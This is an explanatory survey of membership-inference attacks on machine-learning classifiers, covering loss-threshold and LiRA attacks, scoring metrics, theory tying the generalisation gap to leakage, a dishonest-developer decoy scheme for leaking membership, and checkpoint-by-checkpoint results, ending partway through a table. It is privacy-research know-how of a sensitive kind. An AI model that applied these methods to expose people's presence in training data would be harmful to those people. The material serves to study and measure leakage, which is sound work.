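# Membership-inference attacks and model accuracy: how attack success changes during training and how to compare models fairly

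## What is a membership-inference attack, and how is its success measured?

A membership-inference attack is an attempt to guess whether a given record, such as a photograph, a purchase history or a hospital file, was in a machine-learning model's training data. Researchers call the record a member if it was and a non-member if it was not, and they call the model under attack the target model. The attacker already has the record and wants to learn only whether it is a member. Because this yes-or-no answer is easy to define and score, these attacks have become the usual way to measure how much a model leaks about its training data.

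In medicine, the single bit that a membership-inference attack reveals can be sensitive. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, gave the example of a model that helps to set drug doses for a particular disease. If all its training records come from people with the disease, anyone who establishes that a neighbour's record is among them learns the neighbour's diagnosis. Similar concerns predate the attack on neural networks. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed how to tell whether a person's DNA is in a pooled sample, even when that person contributed less than 0.1% of it. At hundreds of thousands of points on the genome, they measured whether the pool's variant frequencies were shifted slightly towards the person's own variants,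 then added up the shifts. The summary frequencies of a genetic disease study could therefore reveal whether a particular person took part.

How much membership reveals depends on the dataset. Shokri and colleagues also attacked a model trained on 10,000 Texas hospital stays. For half of the medical procedures the model predicts, more than 70% of the records they flagged were true members, compared with 50% for blind guessing. But membership in that dataset mainly reveals that someone stayed in a Texas hospital. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue that an attack threatens privacy only if it reveals something new and does so almost without error, and they conclude that the published attacks are weak threats under realistic conditions. Whether or not they are right, the attack is useful for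 measuring how strongly a model depends on individual records, and much of the evidence comes from collections of small photographs in which nobody's privacy is at stake.

### The guessing game

Researchers define an attack's success through a game between a challenger, who trains the model, and an attacker. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) gives the following version.

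1. The challenger draws a training set at random from a population of records and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On one side the challenger picks a record from the training set, on the other a fresh record from the same population that is not in the training set.
3. The attacker receives the record together with its correct label.
4. The attacker queries the model, draws further records from the population if they help, and answers "member" or "non-member".

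The attacker wins if the answer matches the coin flip. An attacker who ignores the model wins half the time on average. Because members and non-members come from the same population, doing consistently better than that requires information from the model.

An attack's success rate is an average over many rounds of a game, and what it measures depends on what changes between rounds. Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021) distinguish several cases in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*. If the model stays fixed and each round uses a new record, the success rate measures how much that model leaks. If the record stays fixed and each round uses a newly trained model, it measures how exposed the person behind the record is.

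### Accuracy, loss and overfitting

The attacks work because models tend to behave differently on the records they were fitted to. A classifier outputs a probability for each possible class for every record it is given. Its accuracy is the share of records for which the most probable class is correct. This is called training accuracy when measured on members and test accuracy when measured on unseen records from the same distribution.

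Loss is a finer measure. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. At $p = 0.99$ the loss is 0.01, at $p = 0.5$ it is 0.69, and at $p = 0.01$ it is 4.6. Training adjusts the model step by step to lower the average loss on the members.

A model overfits when it does much better on its members than on other records. The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, in percentage points. The loss gap is mean test loss minus mean training loss, and the loss ratio is mean test loss divided by mean training loss. These measures can disagree, as they do for three models that Jebreel, Sánchez, Khalil and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) trained for *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are standard sets of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in 10 and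 100 classes; Purchase-100 holds shopping records.

| Dataset | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Generalisation gap | Training loss | Test loss | Loss gap | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.94% | 93.63% | 6.3 points | 0.0032 | 0.2272 | 0.224 | 71.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.75% | 69.30% | 27.5 points | 0.1198 | 1.2172 | 1.097 | 10.2 |
| Purchase-100 | 99.70% | 94.91% | 4.8 points | 0.1096 | 0.1861 | 0.077 | 1.7 |

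The CIFAR-10 and Purchase-100 models look similar in accuracy, but their loss ratios differ by a factor of about forty. Once a model classifies nearly every member correctly, its accuracy on members can barely improve, but its confidence in those answers can keep rising, which lowers its loss. The CIFAR-100 model has by far the largest gaps in accuracy and loss, yet its loss ratio is a seventh of the CIFAR-10 model's.

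### The loss-threshold attack

The simplest attack classifies a record by its loss. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) query the target model once with the record, compute the loss from the probability of the correct label, and call the record a member if the loss is below a fixed threshold. They set the threshold to the model's average training loss, which developers often publish.

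The attack does well for how little effort it takes. On CIFAR-10, 69% of the records it flagged were members, and on CIFAR-100, 87% were. It caught more than 99% of all members on both datasets. With the earlier attack of Shokri and colleagues, which requires training many extra models, 72 to 74% of flagged records were members on CIFAR-10 and more than 99% on CIFAR-100.

Two rates describe any such rule. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members it flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members it wrongly flags. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the CIFAR-10 figures imply that the attack, which flagged nearly all the members, also flagged about 44% of the non-members.

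No single loss threshold suits every record, because records differ in difficulty. A clear picture of a ship gets a low loss from almost any competent model, whether or not it was in the training data. An odd picture may have a high loss when it is left out and a moderate loss when it is included. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and, for individual images, compared the losses from models trained on the image with the losses from models that were not. The two sets of losses were far apart for some images and nearly the same for others.

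### LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues built their own attack, LiRA, to judge each record against its own difficulty. It relies on shadow models, which the attacker trains in order to learn how the target behaves with and without a given record. Shokri and colleagues had introduced shadow models to produce examples for a second neural network, which then learned to recognise members. LiRA puts them to a more direct use:

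1. **Train shadow models.** The attacker trains many models like the target on random training sets, half of which contain the record.
2. **Query and rescale.** Each shadow model gives a probability $p$ for the record's correct label. The attacker converts it to the logit scale, $\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretches out the crowded region near 1: a probability of 0.9 becomes 2.2, and 0.999 becomes 6.9.
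3. **Fit two Gaussians.** The attacker computes the mean and variance of the rescaled values from the models that had the record ($\mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}}$) and from those that did not ($\mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}}$).
4. **Compare.** The attacker queries the target model, rescales its answer to $\phi_{\text{obs}}$, and computes the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{obs}};\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{obs}};\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})}.$$

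5. **Decide.** If $\Lambda$ exceeds a threshold, the attacker calls the record a member. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms.

LiRA uses a ratio because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, thresholding the likelihood ratio catches the most true positives of any test with the same false-positive rate. LiRA only approximates this optimal test, since it reduces the whole model to one number and assumes that number follows a normal distribution.

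A made-up example shows how the likelihood-ratio test differs from a loss threshold. Suppose that for an unusual image the "in" values have a mean of 6 and the "out" values a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that the target model gives 5. The ratio is $e^4$, or about 55 to 1 in favour of membership. For an easy image, suppose the means are 7 and 6.8, with the same standard deviation, and the target model gives 7. The ratio is 1.02, which is almost no evidence of membership. A loss threshold would still flag the easy image first, because its loss is lower.

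Brännvall (2026), in *Exponential-Family Membership Inference*, points out that loss, probability and logit all carry the same signal, so the rescaling adds no information, though it does make the bell curves fit. Carlini and colleagues added the attack's components one at a time on CIFAR-10 and measured the share of members caught when only 1 in 1,000 non-members is wrongly flagged. The loss-threshold attack caught 0.0%. Using a separate threshold for each record raised this to 1.7%, the logit scale to 1.9%, Gaussian likelihoods to 5.6%, and extra queries with mirrored and shifted copies of the image to 8.4%.

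The attack requires a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10 at about six minutes each, or roughly a day in total. They put each image in half of the training sets so they could use the same 256 models to test every image. With fewer than about 64 models, the separate variance estimates become unreliable, and Brännvall found that simpler attacks then do better.

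### Scoring an attack

The most obvious score is balanced accuracy, the share of correct guesses when half of the records are members. Random guessing scores 50%. Yeom and colleagues introduced membership advantage, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. The two measures are equivalent, because balanced accuracy is one half plus half the advantage.

Both depend on where the attacker sets the threshold. Plotting TPR against FPR as the threshold moves from strict to lax gives the ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUC. The AUC equals the probability that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, so random guessing scores 0.5. The third common score is TPR at 0.1% FPR, a single strict point on the curve. It is the share of members the attack catches when it wrongly flags only 1 non-member in 1,000, and random guessing scores 0.1%.

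Carlini and colleagues argue for the strict score by comparing two hypothetical attacks. Attack A is certain, and right, about 0.1% of people and guesses at random for the rest. Attack B is right with probability 50.05% about everybody. Both have the same balanced accuracy, since $0.001 \times 1 + 0.999 \times 0.5 = 0.5005$, but attack A exposes one person in a thousand beyond doubt, while attack B is useless in practice. The AUC barely distinguishes them either, since attack A's is at most 0.501 (the paper prints about 51%, which looks like an error). At an FPR of 0.1%, attack A identifies 0.2% of members, only twice the chance rate. At 0.001%, it identifies about 0.1%, a hundred times the chance rate, while attack B is still at chance. The result therefore also depends on how strict the cut-off is, and Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve on a logarithmic scale.

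Real attacks show the same disagreement. Carlini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model to 92% test accuracy, with a generalisation gap of 8 points, and the loss-threshold attack reached a balanced accuracy of about 60%. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack labels as members with the most confidence, only 48% were members, so the attack did no better than guessing on them. The 1% with the highest loss, which it labels as non-members, were all non-members.

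The table gives results from their comparison of attacks, including a 2020 attack by Long and colleagues that makes confident guesses only about unusual records.

| Attack | Balanced accuracy, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | Balanced accuracy, CIFAR-100 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-threshold (Yeom and colleagues) | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models with a neural network (Shokri and colleagues) | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
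| Unusual records only (Long and colleagues) | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| LiRA (Carlini and colleagues) | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

LiRA scores highest on both measures. Its lead over the loss-threshold attack is only about four points in balanced accuracy, but on the strict score the loss-threshold attack detects almost nothing. The attack of Long and colleagues comes last in balanced accuracy and second on the strict score. Jebreel, Sánchez, Khalil and Domingo-Ferrer found a similar reversal when they reran LiRA on CIFAR-10. A variant that needs less compute, using only shadow models trained without the record, had a lower AUC than a global threshold (0.556 against 0.600) but caught over thirty times as many members at 0.1% FPR (3.3% against 0.097%).

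The strict score matters even more because members are usually rare. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the people an attacker might check is in the training data. At the rates Yeom and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, about 2% of the people flagged would be members. At LiRA's 8.4% TPR and 0.1% FPR, 46% would be members, so a flagged person could still plausibly deny being in the training data. If 1 in 10 were a member, LiRA's figure would rise to 90%.

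One weakness of TPR at a low FPR, now the common standard, is that it averages over records and can hide much higher risk for individual ones. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, cite a case in which the average TPR at 0.1% FPR was 4%, but the TPR for single records was as high as 99.9%. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* reports the same pattern for diagnostic models, with near-perfect attacks on some patients even though the aggregate result is close to guessing.

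Jälkö and colleagues also found that the usual procedure overstates leakage. Evaluators usually draw all their training sets from one fixed pool, often using half of it each time, so the models resemble one another more than models trained on fresh data would. This makes the two bell curves too narrow, so they look better separated than they are. If all the spread came from the choice of training data, the estimated variance would be about half the true value, and a record with a true AUC of 0.70 would appear to have an AUC of 0.77. Published LiRA figures are therefore more reliable for comparing models tested under the same procedure than as measures of absolute risk.

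Test accuracy is much easier to obtain than any of these scores, and developers routinely report it. Yeom and colleagues proved a theorem linking attack success to overfitting, which test accuracy does not measure. A model that is right 60% of the time on both members and non-members is a poor model, but it has no generalisation gap. Does balanced accuracy, AUC or TPR at 0.1% FPR follow test accuracy, either during a model's training or across finished models?

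## What does theory say about the generalisation gap and attack success?

The theorem of Yeom and colleagues that ties attack success to overfitting starts from an attacker even cruder than the loss-threshold one. The attacker gives the model a record and answers "member" if the model predicts its class correctly and "non-member" otherwise. This gap attack takes one query and ignores the model's probabilities, so hiding or rounding them does not stop it, as Li, Li and Ribeiro (2021) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models*.

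Two numbers fix the attack's success. Its true-positive rate is the share of members that the model classifies correctly, which is the training accuracy $a_{\text{train}}$. Its false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the model classifies correctly, which is the test accuracy $a_{\text{test}}$. Hence

$$\text{advantage} = a_{\text{train}} - a_{\text{test}} = \text{gap},$$

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{train}} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a_{\text{test}}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\text{gap}}{2}.$$

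Take a model with 100% training accuracy and 92% test accuracy, like the CIFAR-10 model of Carlini and colleagues. Given 100 members and 100 non-members, the gap attack gets all the members right and 8 of the non-members, or 108 out of 200. That is 54%. (Li and colleagues define "advantage" as balanced accuracy minus one half, so their figure for the same attack would be 4 points and not 8.)

Test accuracy affects this attacker's advantage only through its gap from training accuracy. A model that scores 65% on members and 60% on non-members gives the attacker an advantage of 5 percentage points, and so does a model that scores 100% and 95%. The attack's balanced accuracy is 52.5% on both models, but its errors differ. It misses 35% of members on the less accurate model, while on the more accurate one it misses none but wrongly flags 95% of non-members.

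Test accuracy caps the generalisation gap. A model with 95% test accuracy cannot have a gap above 5 points, while one with 60% could have a gap of 40 points. High test accuracy therefore limits how successful the gap attack can be. The attack has no threshold to adjust, so its false-positive rate (FPR) is fixed at the test accuracy, and the formula gives no information about the true-positive rate at 0.1% FPR.

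### From correct answers to losses

Yeom and colleagues proved a more general version for any loss that lies between 0 and some maximum $B$. The attacker computes the record's loss $\ell$ and answers "non-member" with probability $\ell/B$. On average, non-members get that answer more often than members by exactly the difference in their mean losses, divided by $B$:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid \text{non-member}] - \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid \text{member}]}{B}.$$

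The proof assumes that members and non-members come independently from the same population, and it averages over possible training sets. It assumes nothing about the type of model or the shape of the loss distribution. The gap attack is the special case where the loss is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one.

Cross-entropy has no maximum, because a probability near zero gives an arbitrarily large loss, so the theorem applies only if the loss is capped. Suppose the cap $B$ is 10 and the mean losses are 0.1 for members and 0.6 for non-members. The advantage is then only 5 percentage points, even though the mean losses differ sixfold. Answering "non-member" with probability proportional to the loss is equivalent to picking a threshold uniformly between 0 and $B$ and calling everything above it a non-member. The theorem therefore gives the average advantage over all those thresholds,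 and at least one fixed threshold does as well or better. How much better depends on the shapes of the two loss distributions, which can't be determined from their means.

For an exact answer, Yeom and colleagues assumed a shape. They considered regression, where a model predicts a number and its error is the true value minus the prediction. They assumed that errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with standard deviation $\sigma_S$ for members and a larger $\sigma_D$ for non-members, and that the attacker knows both. The attacker picks whichever distribution makes the observed error more likely, which means answering "member" when the error is smaller in size than the point where the two bell curves cross. With $r = \sigma_D/\sigma_S$, the advantage is

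$$\operatorname{erf}\!\left(r\sqrt{\frac{\ln r}{r^2-1}}\right) - \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln r}{r^2-1}}\right),$$

where $\operatorname{erf}(x/\sqrt{2})$ is the probability that a normal variable falls within $x$ standard deviations of its mean.

Developers often publish only one standard error. An attacker who knows only $\sigma_S$ can put the threshold there, and the advantage becomes $\operatorname{erf}(1/\sqrt{2}) - \operatorname{erf}(1/(r\sqrt{2}))$. The two formulas give these values:

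| Ratio $\sigma_D/\sigma_S$ | Advantage, both known | Advantage, only $\sigma_S$ known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 4.6 points | 4.6 points |
| 2 | 32 points | 30 points |
| 10 | 80 points | 60 points |

Leakage depends only on the ratio between a model's typical errors on non-members and on members. A model with typical errors of 1 on members and 2 on non-members leaks as much as one with errors of 100 and 200, although the second is a far worse predictor. The simpler attacker cannot gain more than 68 points, because 32% of members always have errors larger than one standard deviation.

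Yeom and colleagues checked the formulas on gene-expression data from 120 rats, the records of 4,819 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, and the film ratings of 2,416 Netflix users. They varied the overfitting by changing the strength of regularisation or the depth of a decision tree. The results matched the theory when the attacker knew both standard deviations. The attacker who knew only $\sigma_S$ did much better than predicted and sometimes beat the attacker who knew both. The actual errors clustered more tightly around zero than a normal distribution would, so a stricter threshold often worked better than the one derived from the theory. On image classifiers, whose losses are not normally distributed, the results matched the theory less closely, though the attack's advantage still rose with the ratio.

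### An attacker who knows how common members are

Balanced accuracy assumes that half the records are members. Bentley, Gibney and colleagues (2020) dropped that assumption in *Quantifying Membership Inference Vulnerability via Generalization Gap and Other Model Metrics*. They asked what an attacker should do if they see only the predicted class and know the training accuracy, the test accuracy and the share $q$ of records that are members.

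By Bayes' rule, a correctly classified record is more likely to be a member than not when $q\,a_{\text{train}} > (1-q)\,a_{\text{test}}$. A misclassified one is more likely to be a member when $q(1-a_{\text{train}}) > (1-q)(1-a_{\text{test}})$. The attacker simply gives the likelier answer each time, and the expected accuracy is

$$\max\{\,q,\; 1-q,\; q\,a_{\text{train}} + (1-q)(1-a_{\text{test}})\,\}.$$

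The first two terms are the accuracy of always answering "member" and always answering "non-member". No attacker with only this information can do better.

For the model with 100% training and 92% test accuracy, the formula gives 54% at $q = 0.5$, as before. If only 1 record in 10 is a member, always answering "non-member" is right 90% of the time, while answering "member" whenever the model classifies a record correctly is right 17% of the time. The model's predictions don't help this attacker until members make up about 48% of the records.

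Equal gaps guarantee equal attack success only when members and non-members are equally common. Otherwise, success can also depend on test accuracy itself. Suppose 70% of the records are members. Against the model that scores 65% in training and 60% in testing, the attacker can do no better than always answering "member", which is right 70% of the time. The model that scores 100% and 95% makes mistakes only on non-members, so the attacker can identify those records and is right 71.5% of the time.

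Bentley and colleagues compared their strategy with the shadow-model attack of Shokri and colleagues on a badly overfitted CIFAR-10 model trained on 10,000 images. Their strategy, which relies on the gap alone, reached 74.6% accuracy, compared with 79.3% for the shadow-model attack. Adding the model's confidence, sorted into bins, raised their strategy's accuracy to 77.8%. The gap explains much less of the attack's success on some of the datasets in Shokri and colleagues' paper. For shopping records in 100 classes, the gap predicts that 60% of flagged records will be members, but 94% of those flagged by the shadow-model attack were members.

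Li and colleagues ran the attacks known in 2021 on several datasets and found that none had more than 1.5 times the gap attack's advantage, except on handwritten digits, where every attack nearly failed. They concluded that the gap is an excellent estimate of a model's vulnerability to existing attacks. Later results contradict this. On the CIFAR-10 model with an 8-point gap, LiRA has a balanced accuracy of 63.8%, which is an advantage of 27.6 points, or about 3.5 times the gap. Even the loss-threshold attack's advantage is more than twice the gap.

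### Leakage without a gap

A generalisation gap is sufficient for leakage, since anyone can run the gap attack, but it is not necessary. A training procedure could copy its dataset into the model file without changing the gap. Such a leak would be easy to spot, and the result might not work as a model, so Yeom and colleagues constructed a subtler case. In their construction, a dishonest developer leaks membership through the model's answers while leaving its ordinary behaviour almost unchanged.

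The developer and the attacker share $k$ secret keys. Both can use each key to turn a record into a decoy, which is a meaningless input paired with an arbitrary label.

1. The developer computes the decoys of every training record.
2. The developer makes the model return the decoy label whenever it receives the decoy input, and leaves the model alone everywhere else.
3. The attacker takes a record of interest, computes its decoy inputs and sends them to the model.
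4. If all $k$ answers match the decoy labels, the attacker answers "member".

For a non-member, the answers match only by chance, with probability $c^{-k}$ for $c$ classes and $k$ keys. With 10 classes and three keys, that is 1 in 1,000. The attacker's advantage is $1 - \mu - c^{-k}$, where $\mu$ is the usually tiny probability that a freshly drawn record is already in the training data.

The decoys barely affect the gap, because ordinary inputs almost never coincide with them. Yeom and colleagues started from a stable training procedure, meaning that replacing a single training record hardly changes the expected loss on that record. Averaged over training sets, this change equals the loss gap, so a stable procedure does not overfit. Adding decoys for $n$ records raises the upper bound on the gap by at most $knB/2^d + \mu$, where $d$ is the number of bits in an input. A 28-by-28-pixel greyscale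 image has 6,272 bits, so the first term is negligible. The proof requires a bounded loss, a finite set of possible inputs, and features that determine the label.

It also lets the developer edit the model freely. In a practical version, Yeom and colleagues added the decoys to the training data and trained image classifiers in the normal way, with three keys. For all but the smallest networks, the attacker's advantage was at least 90 points on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The larger digit classifiers had generalisation gaps below 2 points, so the gap attack would have been right less than 51% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the gap was 46 points or more, and the decoy attack did about as well there as on the digits. Adding the decoys lowered test accuracy by 1.4 to 4.7 points, depending on the dataset.

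*Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018) reports that attacks can also succeed when developers are honest, on models that nobody has tampered with and that generalise well. The exposed records were those with a unique influence on the model. Methods that reduce overfitting can weaken such influences but cannot remove them all, because some are necessary for accurate predictions.

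### Limits on every possible attack

The gap attack sets a floor under the best attack's success. For a ceiling, Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida (2023), in *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, considered an attacker with full access to the model's parameters, the training procedure and the data distribution. They compared two distributions, that of a trained model paired with one of its members and that of a trained model paired with a fresh record. If $\Delta$ is the total variation distance between them (the largest difference in probability that they assign to any event), the best possible balanced accuracy is

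$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\Delta}{2}.$$

This has the same form as the gap formula, with $\Delta$ in place of the gap. The ceiling applies to the gap attack, so the gap cannot exceed $\Delta$.

Overfitting can raise $\Delta$ to 1. Aubinais and colleagues proved this for regression models whose training loss goes to zero, provided the outcome varies continuously even among records with the same features. The model then matches its members' outcomes almost exactly, and it has almost no chance of matching an unseen record's outcome as closely. In one simulation, after 2,500 training steps, every member had a loss below one millionth, while almost no unseen record did.

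Large datasets can push $\Delta$ towards 0. If the records take only a limited number of distinct values, $\Delta$ is at most $C/(2\sqrt{n})$ for any training procedure, where $n$ is the number of training records and $C$ measures how varied the population is. For 100 equally common values, $C$ is about 10. With 10,000 training records, $\Delta$ is then at most 0.05 and no attack can average more than 52.5%. Photographs are far more varied, so the bound offers them little protection.

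Training with differential privacy limits the success of any membership-inference attack. A training procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if changing one record never multiplies the probability of any outcome by more than $e^{\varepsilon}$. Yeom and colleagues showed that this limits every attacker's advantage to $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$, which is about 10.5 points at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ but gives no limit at $\varepsilon = 1$. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) gives a tighter limit of $1/(1+e^{-\varepsilon})$ on balanced accuracy, which is 52.5% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 73% at $\varepsilon = 1$. This limit also applies to the gap attack, so a model trained with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ has an expected generalisation gap of at most 5 points.

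Without such a guarantee, the ceiling on attack success is hard to establish because it depends on whole distributions of models and records. Aubinais and colleagues also stress that when one attack fails, another may still succeed.

### Why the same gap can hide different amounts of leakage

Attacks can differ widely in success at the same generalisation gap, as a problem simpler than classification shows. Suppose 100 people each contribute 10,000 independent measurements, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and a curator publishes the average of each measurement. A record's loss is its squared distance from the published averages. The mean loss is 9,900 for members and 10,100 for non-members, a difference of 2%. Individual losses have a standard deviation of about 141, because some people's measurements are more unusual than others', so the best loss threshold identifies membership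 correctly about 76% of the time.

An attacker who knows the population's true averages can do far better by removing that variation. For each measurement, the attacker multiplies the person's deviation from the true average by the published figure's deviation from it, then adds up the products. Non-members score about 0, with a standard deviation of 10. Members score about 100, because each member's own deviation is included in the published one with a weight of one hundredth. The groups are ten standard deviations apart, so the attack is almost never wrong. The loss gap is the same for both attackers, but the second accounts for each record's difficulty, as LiRA does with images.

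Gaucher, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks*, proved that this attack works however the curator produces the estimates, as long as they are accurate enough. With $n$ people and $d > n$ measurements, it flags at least one member with high probability, at a false-positive rate of at most $1/(2n)$, whenever the typical error per measurement is well below $\sqrt{d}/n$. In the example that limit is 1, and the plain averages have an error of 0.1. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each average would still leave the two groups about three standard deviations apart. For errors near the limit, some differentially private methods block the attack. Accuracy itself forces leakage here, but only when thousands of quantities are estimated accurately from few people, which is much more demanding than classifying most images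 correctly.

An average gap also hides differences between records. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) derives a separate expected loss gap for each record in linear regression with normally distributed data. The gap is largest for records that have unusual features and are hard to predict, and it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the dataset grows. Two models can have the same average gap even if the gap is similar for all members of one and concentrated in a few members of the other. An attack designed to make confident detections would do much better against the second model.

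Attack success also depends on what the attacker knows about the population. In the averaging example, the attacker knew the true population averages, which a real attacker would have to estimate. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (2025) proves that in some simple settings any successful attack needs many more samples from the population than the model was trained on. The same model can therefore be safe from an attacker with few samples and exposed to one with many, even though its generalisation gap is the same.

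In experiments, *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that attack success generally rose with the accuracy gap but could differ by up to a factor of ten between models with the same gap. The theory guarantees the gap attack an 8-point advantage against a model with an 8-point gap, but it does not predict LiRA's advantage of 27.6 points.

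## How does attack success change over a training run?

To track attack success during training, researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at successive points in one training run and attack each copy. The architecture, members and non-members stay the same, so the checkpoints differ only in how long the model has trained, usually measured in epochs, or full passes over the training data. In most published runs, test accuracy and attack success both rise, but at very different rates. Late in training, a small gain in accuracy can come with a large increase in attack success.

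### Six checkpoints of one image classifier

*Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, by Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban, has the clearest figures. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, on half of the 60,000 CIFAR images, saved it at six points, and ran LiRA against each checkpoint. The table adds the generalisation gap and the balanced accuracy that the gap attack would reach, which is 50% plus half the gap.

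| Checkpoint | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Generalisation gap | Gap attack, balanced accuracy | LiRA, TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 67.4% | 8.5 points | 54.3% | 0.10% |
| 2 | 86.0% | 68.3% | 17.7 points | 58.9% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 72.3% | 21.3 points | 60.7% | 4.60% |
| 4 | 97.4% | 73.2% | 24.2 points | 62.1% | 8.31% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 75.7% | 24.1 points | 62.1% | 14.63% |
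| 6 | 100% | 76.8% | 23.2 points | 61.6% | 18.28% |

Test accuracy and LiRA's TPR both rose from each checkpoint to the next, but not in a fixed ratio. Test accuracy grew by 0.9 points from checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 2 and again from checkpoint 3 to checkpoint 4, while the TPR hardly changed in the first case and rose by 3.7 points in the second.

Rahmani and colleagues conclude from these results that a model with a larger gap is easier to attack. That fits the first four checkpoints but not the last two. Between checkpoints 4 and 6, the gap shrinks by a point because training accuracy is already near its maximum while test accuracy is still improving. The gap attack would therefore do slightly worse at checkpoint 6 than at checkpoint 4, yet LiRA identifies more than twice as many members.

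Most of those extra members must be images that the model already classified correctly at checkpoint 4, but on which its confidence later changed. The model still misclassified only 2.6% of members at that point, while the share that LiRA identified rose by 10 percentage points.

Whether attacks are weak early in training depends on the metric. At checkpoint 1, LiRA's TPR equals the chance level of 0.1%, but the gap attack would be right about 54% of the time, so the model leaks some information. At checkpoint 2, the gap attack would be right 59% of the time, while LiRA's TPR is only 0.16%. If LiRA scored all 60,000 images, it flagged 48 members and 30 non-members, a difference that could easily be noise. Early in this run, the model's answers carry a little information about many images but hardly ever enough to identify a member with confidence.

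These results all come from one training run. The paper does not give the epochs of the checkpoints or specify whether the images were CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, though it compares its scores with a CIFAR-10 result. Jebreel and Sánchez's rerun of LiRA on CIFAR-10 gives some idea of the noise. It caught 4.0% of members, give or take 1.1 points, at an even stricter false-positive rate of 0.001%. Relative swings of that size, about a quarter, could account for much of the difference between checkpoints 5 and 6, but not for the doubling between checkpoints 4 and 6.

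### Shadow models from the wrong stage of training

A more serious omission is that Rahmani and colleagues do not say how many shadow models they used, or whether they stopped training them at the same point as the checkpoint under attack. LiRA compares the target's output with those of its shadow models, so it can give wrong results if the shadow models have trained for much longer than the target.

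In the made-up example used to explain LiRA, fully trained shadow models average 6 on the logit scale for the unusual image if they trained on it and 2 if they did not. For the easy image, the averages are 7 and 6.8. An early checkpoint is less confident about everything. Suppose it gives the unusual image 1.5 if the image is a member and 1 if it is not, and gives the easy image 3 in both cases. The logarithm of LiRA's ratio is then about −10 for the unusual image if it is a member, −12 if it is not, and −0.8 for the easy image in both cases. LiRA therefore ranks the easy image as more likely to be a member, regardless of which images the model trained on, and the small difference that membership makes to the unusual image's score is lost. Shadow models stopped at the same point would have given averages that fit a half-trained model.

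Part of LiRA's failure at checkpoint 1 could therefore be due to the attack itself. The size of this effect is unknown, but other kinds of mismatch between shadow and target models have weakened attacks. When Rahmani and colleagues trained a target on randomly altered copies of its images, using shadow models trained the same way made LiRA up to five times as successful as using ordinary ones. When several kinds of alteration were combined, however, matching made the attack weaker. In tests on image generators, *White-box Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models* (2023) varied the training length of both target and shadow models and found that attack success depended closely on whether the shadow models fitted their training data to the same degree as the target did.

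### Twenty checkpoints on CIFAR-100

In *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran six attacks against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 every 10 epochs up to epoch 200. Besides LiRA, they used RMIA, which compares a record's likelihood ratio with those of other records from the population. Three others apply a separate threshold to each class, using either the model's confidence in the correct label or a measure of how spread out its probabilities are. The sixth, Merlin, checks whether small disturbances to the image tend to raise the loss.

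Attack success, measured as balanced accuracy, rose steadily over the run and correlated strongly with the generalisation gap. Merlin was the exception and stayed weak throughout. The model's own accuracy and loss at selected epochs show that the run had distinct phases:

| Epoch | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Generalisation gap | Training loss | Test loss | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
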